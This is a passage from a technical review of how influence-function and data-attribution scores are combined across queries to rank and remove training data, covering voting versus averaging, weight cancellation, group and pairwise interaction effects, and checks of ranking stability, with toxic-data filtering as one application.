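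Counting how many planted errors a ranking finds takes less compute than retraining, but there is reason for caution about this test. With averaging, the count had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.7 with accuracy after retraining. With voting on Mistral, the correlation was 0.8 to 0.9 for TracIn and DataInf but 0.4 for cosine influence.

### Did voting cause the improvement?

The rank and vote rules also differ from the average by excluding validation queries that the model answers wrongly. Those queries tend to have the longest gradients, so they carry the most weight in an average of TracIn scores. Dropping them could have improved the ranking even without voting. That would also help explain why cosine influence, which already divides out gradient length, gained nothing.

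The rules also rank the examples separately for each layer, so a layer with large gradients can't dominate as it can in an average. The gain could come from treating queries equally, treating layers equally, or leaving out the failed queries. Averaging over only the correctly answered queries would have isolated the effect of leaving out the failed ones.

The number of examples each list votes on also matters. Under the main rule, each list votes on 1,350 examples from a training set of 4,500. In a separate check on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, TracIn and DataInf caught the most wrong labels when each list voted on 10 to 50 examples, at most about 1% of the data. Cosine influence did better with longer lists.

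Combined scores are also well suited to finding wrong labels. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* that corrupted examples are likely to harm every query, so a method that gives each example a single value can find them. Documents that teach separate dangerous facts would each affect different queries, so a rule that works well on flipped labels may miss them.

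### Cancellation within a weight

The same experiments tested an earlier claim about which parts of a network to use. In 2022, Yeh and colleagues argued that some weights receive large gradients from many training examples, but that these gradients cancel and leave the weight almost unchanged. Such a weight still adds large amounts to influence scores. They proposed leaving these weights out, and measured the problem in each layer with the ratio

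cancellation = (sum of the lengths of the examples' gradients) / (length of the actual change in the weights)

A value of 1 means that all the gradients point the same way. Yeh and colleagues found less cancellation in the word embeddings, the first layer of a language model, and concluded that this layer was best for estimating influence.

*First is Not Really Better Than Last* confirms the measurement but disputes the conclusion. In the three models for which the paper gives figures, average cancellation was between 2.2 and 3.5 in the embeddings and higher in every other group of layers. But the correlation between cancellation and accuracy after filtering stayed between −0.4 and 0.4 for every rule used to combine the scores.

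A weight can still be useful when its training gradients cancel. Suppose a mislabelled example has gradient (1, −5) on two weights, a correct one has gradient (1, 5), and a query has gradient (1, 1). The two training gradients cancel completely on the second weight, so the ratio there is infinite and the weight does not move. Using only the first weight gives both examples a score of 1, but using both weights gives −4 for the mislabelled example and 6 for the correct one, so the second weight separates them. The paper proves a general version of this result, which shows that such weights can help but not how often they do.

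The two studies also differ in that Yeh and colleagues removed the examples that opposed one prediction at a time, whereas the newer experiments filtered the data for a whole validation set. How well a layer performed depended on the aggregation rule. With averaging, TracIn scores from Mistral's final layer, the classification head, ranked twelfth among the configurations, but with voting they tied for first.

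### Requiring the mean score and the mean rank to agree

In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) used two rules together. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on LIMO, a small curated set of worked solutions to mathematics problems, and compared its answers to the MATH500 benchmark questions before and after. They put the questions whose answers changed from wrong to right in one set of queries, and those whose answers changed from right to wrong in another.

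The target answer for each query was the fine-tuned model's answer, right or wrong. On the spoiled queries, a helpful document therefore makes a wrong answer more likely and is a candidate for removal. On the corrected queries, the candidates are the documents that help least.

Within each set, Humane and colleagues calculated every document's mean score and mean rank, and removed a document only if it passed a threshold on both. Using ranks protects against a single query with very large scores. In the four-document example, multiplying query 1's scores by 100 makes A and D the bottom two by mean score, while B and C are the bottom two by mean rank. Requiring a document to be in the bottom two on both measures would then remove nothing. Removing a fixed share of the data this way means loosening the thresholds until enough documents pass both, so the result depends on how well the two rankings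 agree.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three mathematics benchmarks after fine-tuning on the remaining data. Mid-PPL keeps examples that the model finds neither very easy nor very hard to predict, and RDS+ compares internal representations.

| Data removed | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| 10% at random | 78.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| 20% that help least on corrected answers | 79.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
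| 10% that help most on spoiled answers | 78.8 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| 10% that meet both conditions | 81.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 |
| 10% chosen by RDS+ | 80.2 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 10% chosen by Mid-PPL | 80.5 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Using both sets of queries gave the best result on GSM8K, 2.7 points above random removal but only 0.6 points above Mid-PPL, which uses no queries. The lead over random removal on AMC23 was tiny, 11.6% to 10.9%. AMC23 scores are multiples of 1/320, presumably from 40 problems with eight attempts each, so these percentages correspond to 37 and 35 correct attempts.

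Each figure comes from a single training run, which makes the GSM8K result hard to trust. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a similar model on random selections with five seeds, and its GSM8K scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. They selected 5% of a different dataset, so the spread may be smaller when removing only a tenth of LIMO. If the spread were the same, each method would need about eight runs for a gap of 2.7 points to reach two standard errors.

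The experiment also didn't test the mean score or the mean rank alone, so we can't tell whether requiring both helped. When Humane and colleagues removed half the data instead, they dropped the rank condition. They squared each document's two mean scores, kept the signs, divided by a measure of spread and subtracted one result from the other. This method still did best on GSM8K and AMC23, but random removal did slightly better on OlympiadBench.

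The benefit did not clearly carry over to another model. Humane and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the data chosen with Llama's scores, and every fine-tuned model scored between 95.7% and 95.8% on GSM8K. Training on the full dataset gave the best result on OlympiadBench.

### Removing toxic and hazardous data

Experiments on unsafe data are closer to the goal of removing a capability. The most informative is *IF-GUIDE*, where removing the top tenth of documents by average influence lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, use it as their main example of why a ranking needs testing before anyone acts on it. They report that removing half of the documents lowered toxicity by 33% but also worsened the model's general prediction of text by 21% and its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a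 passage's last word, by 13%.

Matlin and colleagues list three things that the document scores had mixed together: common function words that toxic and non-toxic text share, isolated tokens with extreme scores in otherwise non-toxic text, and toxic passages. To deal with the shared words, the revised method in *IF-GUIDE* subtracts the gradients of non-toxic queries from those of toxic ones when it combines queries, so documents score highly only if they help more with toxic text than with non-toxic text.

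For example, let the first component of a gradient stand for common words and the second for toxicity. The toxic queries have an average gradient of (10, 1), and the non-toxic queries have an average of (10, 0). An ordinary document with gradient (1, 0) scores 10 on the toxic average and outranks a toxic document with gradient (0.5, 3), which scores 8. Subtracting the non-toxic average from the toxic one gives (0, 1), on which the ordinary document scores 0 and the toxic one scores 3. The new score is still a weighted sum of the original scores, with negative weights for the non-toxic queries, so it needs only one combined gradient.

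The revised method then looks for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, amounting to 2% of the training text, and penalizes the model for learning them during pretraining. This cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models of up to a billion parameters, without the loss of fluency. The improvement is far larger than any produced by changing the aggregation rule alone, but besides combining queries differently, the method also worked on tokens instead of documents and penalized text instead of deleting it.

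Quirke and colleagues also combined their questions before scoring in their biosecurity experiment, where removing the top tokens had a far larger effect than removing random ones. These results suggest that averaging over queries can find text that matters, especially when the unit is small. They don't show whether a maximum or a vote over the same questions would have found more.

### Why a set's effect differs from the sum of its scores

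A removal experiment can give disappointing results even if every influence score is exact, because documents interact. Duplication is the clearest case. For example, a model might have one parameter and a quadratic training loss with a total curvature of 10, where eight copies of a document each contribute 1 to that curvature and have gradient g. When one copy is removed, the remaining copies and the other documents limit how far the parameter moves.

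Removing one copy moves the parameter by g/(10 − 1), or about 0.11g. Removing all eight leaves a curvature of only 2, so the parameter moves by 8g/(10 − 8) = 4g, which is 4.5 times the 0.89g we get by adding eight single-removal effects. The influence-function estimate is slightly worse than that sum, because it uses the full curvature throughout and predicts 0.8g.

If we instead add eight new copies, the curvature rises from 10 to 18 and the parameter moves by 8g/18, or 0.44g, but the sum predicts 0.8g. Summed scores therefore tend to overstate the effect of adding similar documents and understate the effect of removing them.

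Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how serious this is in logistic regression. They formed 1,700 groups on each of five datasets, with each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Many groups were chosen to have similar features or gradients. The summed scores usually underestimated the effect of removing a group, sometimes badly, but ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

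The underestimation did not hold for groups whose removal lowered the loss on the test example. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the sum and the true effect need not correlate well, so the good ordering on those datasets and models is not guaranteed on others.

### Adding the interactions between pairs

Heo and colleagues estimate part of what the sum leaves out. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(dᵢ), which is proportional to the shift in the parameters when we remove document i. If H_q is the matrix of second derivatives of the query's loss and n is the number of training documents, removing a set S raises the query's loss by approximately

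(sum of influence scores in S) + (1/2n²) × (sum over all pairs i, j in S of uᵢᵀ H_q uⱼ)

The pairs include each document paired with itself. A pair's term is positive when the two documents shift the model in similar directions, as measured by the query's loss, and negative when they shift it in opposite directions.

Suppose ten near-identical documents each have a score of 0.02, and each pair's term, divided by n², is 0.002. The scores add up to 0.2, and the 100 pairs, counted at half weight, add another 0.1, for a total of 0.3. If the ten documents shift the model in unrelated directions, only the ten self-pairs count, and the total is 0.21. If the ten near-identical documents are harmful, with scores of −0.02, the pairs still add 0.1, so the predicted effect shrinks from −0.2 to −0.1. This matches the exception that Koh and colleagues found.

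After the correction, a set's effect is no longer additive over documents, but it is still additive over queries, so it can still be averaged over them. H_q for the average loss is the average of the individual queries' matrices, so the pair terms average in the same way as the scores.

However, the correction by Heo and colleagues covers only one source of interaction. It corrects the estimate of how the query's loss responds to a shift in the parameters, but still uses the ordinary estimate of the shift itself, which was the source of the error in the example of eight copies. An earlier method by Basu and colleagues corrects the estimate of the shift, but it was unstable in Heo and colleagues' experiments. Adding it to the newer correction either made little difference or made the results much worse.

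These experiments used six dataset and model combinations, from logistic regression to a small image network, with groups of similar examples chosen to be difficult. The rank correlation between plain summed influence and the true effect of removal ranged from strong to almost zero. Adding the pair terms raised the correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67. So the high correlations in logistic regression do not carry over reliably to neural networks.

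Heo and colleagues also used their estimate to select data for Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they chose 5% of about 270,000 examples, adding one at a time and penalizing overlap with those already chosen. The table gives averages over five seeds.

| Selection method | All seven tasks | Without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| Highest influence scores | 57.3 | 63.6 |
| LESS | 61.2 | 64.4 |
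| Influence with pair terms | 66.9 | 69.2 |

Choosing the documents with the highest scores did worse than random selection, mostly because of GSM8K, where it reached 19.4 compared with 46.8 for random selection. Adding the pair terms raised the result above random selection. Reduced redundancy is probably a large part of the reason, since in smaller experiments on handwritten digits the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes. But the self-pairs also penalize any document that changes the model a lot, even if it doesn't repeat another, so some of the gain may come from avoiding documents with large gradients, which cosine influence does more simply.

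### Adding over documents before combining queries

One option is to replace influence scores with values that account for interactions between examples. Data Shapley does this by averaging the effect of adding an example to every possible subset of the other examples. But Tian and colleagues note that choosing the m examples with the highest Shapley values can still do no better than choosing at random.

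This happens because of the order of the calculations. An example's average Shapley value over validation queries equals its Shapley value for overall validation accuracy. Once this average replaces the separate values, the scores no longer show whether two examples help with the same query or with different ones.

Tian and colleagues argue that the model usually answers a query correctly once a set of documents' total value for that query passes a threshold. They prove this under the assumption that each training example either never helps or never hurts with a given query, and report that violations are rare in practice. It is therefore more useful to add up the documents' values for each query before combining the queries.

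Documents with the same summed score can also differ in how much their removal matters. Suppose a model answers a query correctly as long as the documents left in training have a total score of at least 2 on it. Three documents score 3 each on query 1, and one document scores 3 on query 2. If all other scores are zero, the four documents have the same sum. Removing two of the first three takes away a total of 6, but the model still answers query 1 because the remaining document scores 3. The model fails query 2 if its only document is removed, although this takes away only 3.

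The thresholds are hard to estimate, so the method of Tian and colleagues, called NASH, replaces them with a smooth curve. It selects the set M with the highest value of

−[exp(−λ × total of M on query 1) + … + exp(−λ × total of M on query m)]

where λ is a positive constant. Raising a query's total from 0 to 1 improves this value more than raising it from 5 to 6, so the method favours queries that the set does not yet serve well. NASH beat ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size tested, on models that included BERT and Llama-2-7B. It also beat influence functions and TracIn, though those used the simple rule of taking the highest scores. The formula accepts any additive scores, but the experiments concern selection, and someone removing a capability would want the opposite preference. They would need to keep removing documents for a query until its total fell below the threshold.

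### Small random sets and whole families

In *MathaMAGICal*, adding the influence scores of text blocks predicted the effect of removing them very well for small random sets over a short stretch of training. The model had 152 million parameters and learned from web text mixed with arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts, verbal procedures and traces of computer code. The researchers computed influence over 100 training steps, removed random sets containing 1% of the text blocks, and retrained 48 times. They did this at four stages of learning and compared predicted with actual changes separately for each of eight queries. The median rank correlation was at least 0.86 at every stage and at least 0.99 at three of them.

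The researchers then deleted whole families. Worked examples had an average score near zero because they were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. Summing the family's scores would therefore predict that deleting it has little effect. But when the researchers continued training for eight passes without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. It solved 126 after they deleted the single facts, and about 140 after they deleted either of the other two families.

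Format may explain part of this collapse. The worked examples were the only family in the same layout as the test, so a model without them may have been able to do some arithmetic but unable to present it in the required way. A family's share of the extreme scores predicted the order of the damage across all four families. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a random order would match one time in 24.

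### Checking whether a ranking is stable

Retraining takes a lot of computing, so it makes sense to check first whether a ranking would survive a different choice of queries. This needs only the influence matrix:

1. Split the queries at random into two halves.
2. Apply the whole procedure, including any normalization, to each half.
3. Count how many documents are in the top k of both rankings, and divide by k.
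4. Calculate the rank correlation over all documents.
5. Repeat with perhaps 100 different splits, and look at the spread as well as the average.

If two rankings of n documents are unrelated, their top k documents overlap by a fraction k/n on average. For the top 1,000 of 100,000 documents, the overlap must therefore exceed 1% to be better than chance.

Both measures are necessary because the correlation between two rankings can look reassuring even when their top documents overlap poorly. Suppose documents' true average effects have a standard deviation of 1, their scores on single queries vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 5, and everything is normally distributed. The table compares rankings by average score from two separate sets of queries.

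| Queries in each set | Rank correlation | Overlap in top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.48 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 38% |
| 400 | 0.94 | 64% |

With 100 queries in each set, the two rankings look very similar overall, but more than 60% of the documents that one ranking selects for removal are missing from the other's selection. Conversely, if only a few documents matter, the top of the list can be stable while noise determines the order of the rest and keeps the correlation low.

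Splitting the queries in half makes a ranking look less stable than it is, because each ranking then uses only half of them. Drawing queries with replacement keeps the full number, but two such samples share many queries, so their rankings look more alike. If the queries include several wordings of one question, those wordings should stay together. Otherwise both halves contain the same questions, and the check mainly measures sensitivity to wording.

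A good ranking can still have low overlap. For instance, two halves of the 100 river questions should share almost no top documents under the maximum or best rank, so the useful check is to reword each question and see whether the same document comes first. For a general skill, though, low overlap suggests that there are too few queries or that they test different things.

High overlap doesn't prove that a ranking is good either. Documents with very large gradients can come first for any set of queries, and documents in the right format can come first for any multiple-choice test. To detect this, one can also rank documents for a set of unrelated queries in the same format. If the top documents are nearly the same, the ranking is stable but depends little on the capability.

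Resampling the queries also leaves out variation between training runs, which may be the larger problem. *MathaMAGICal* scored the same blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The scores had predicted the results of retraining well within a run, but the rank correlations between runs were between −0.01 and 0.09, and the overlap in the top 5% was close to chance. The patterns for whole families did recur across runs.

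Averaging over runs would help only slowly. If two single runs have a correlation of 0.09, the averages of two separate groups of ten runs would have a correlation of about 0.5. Someone who plans to retrain a model from a new seed may find it more practical to remove documents by source, format or subject than to rely on the exact ranking of individual documents.
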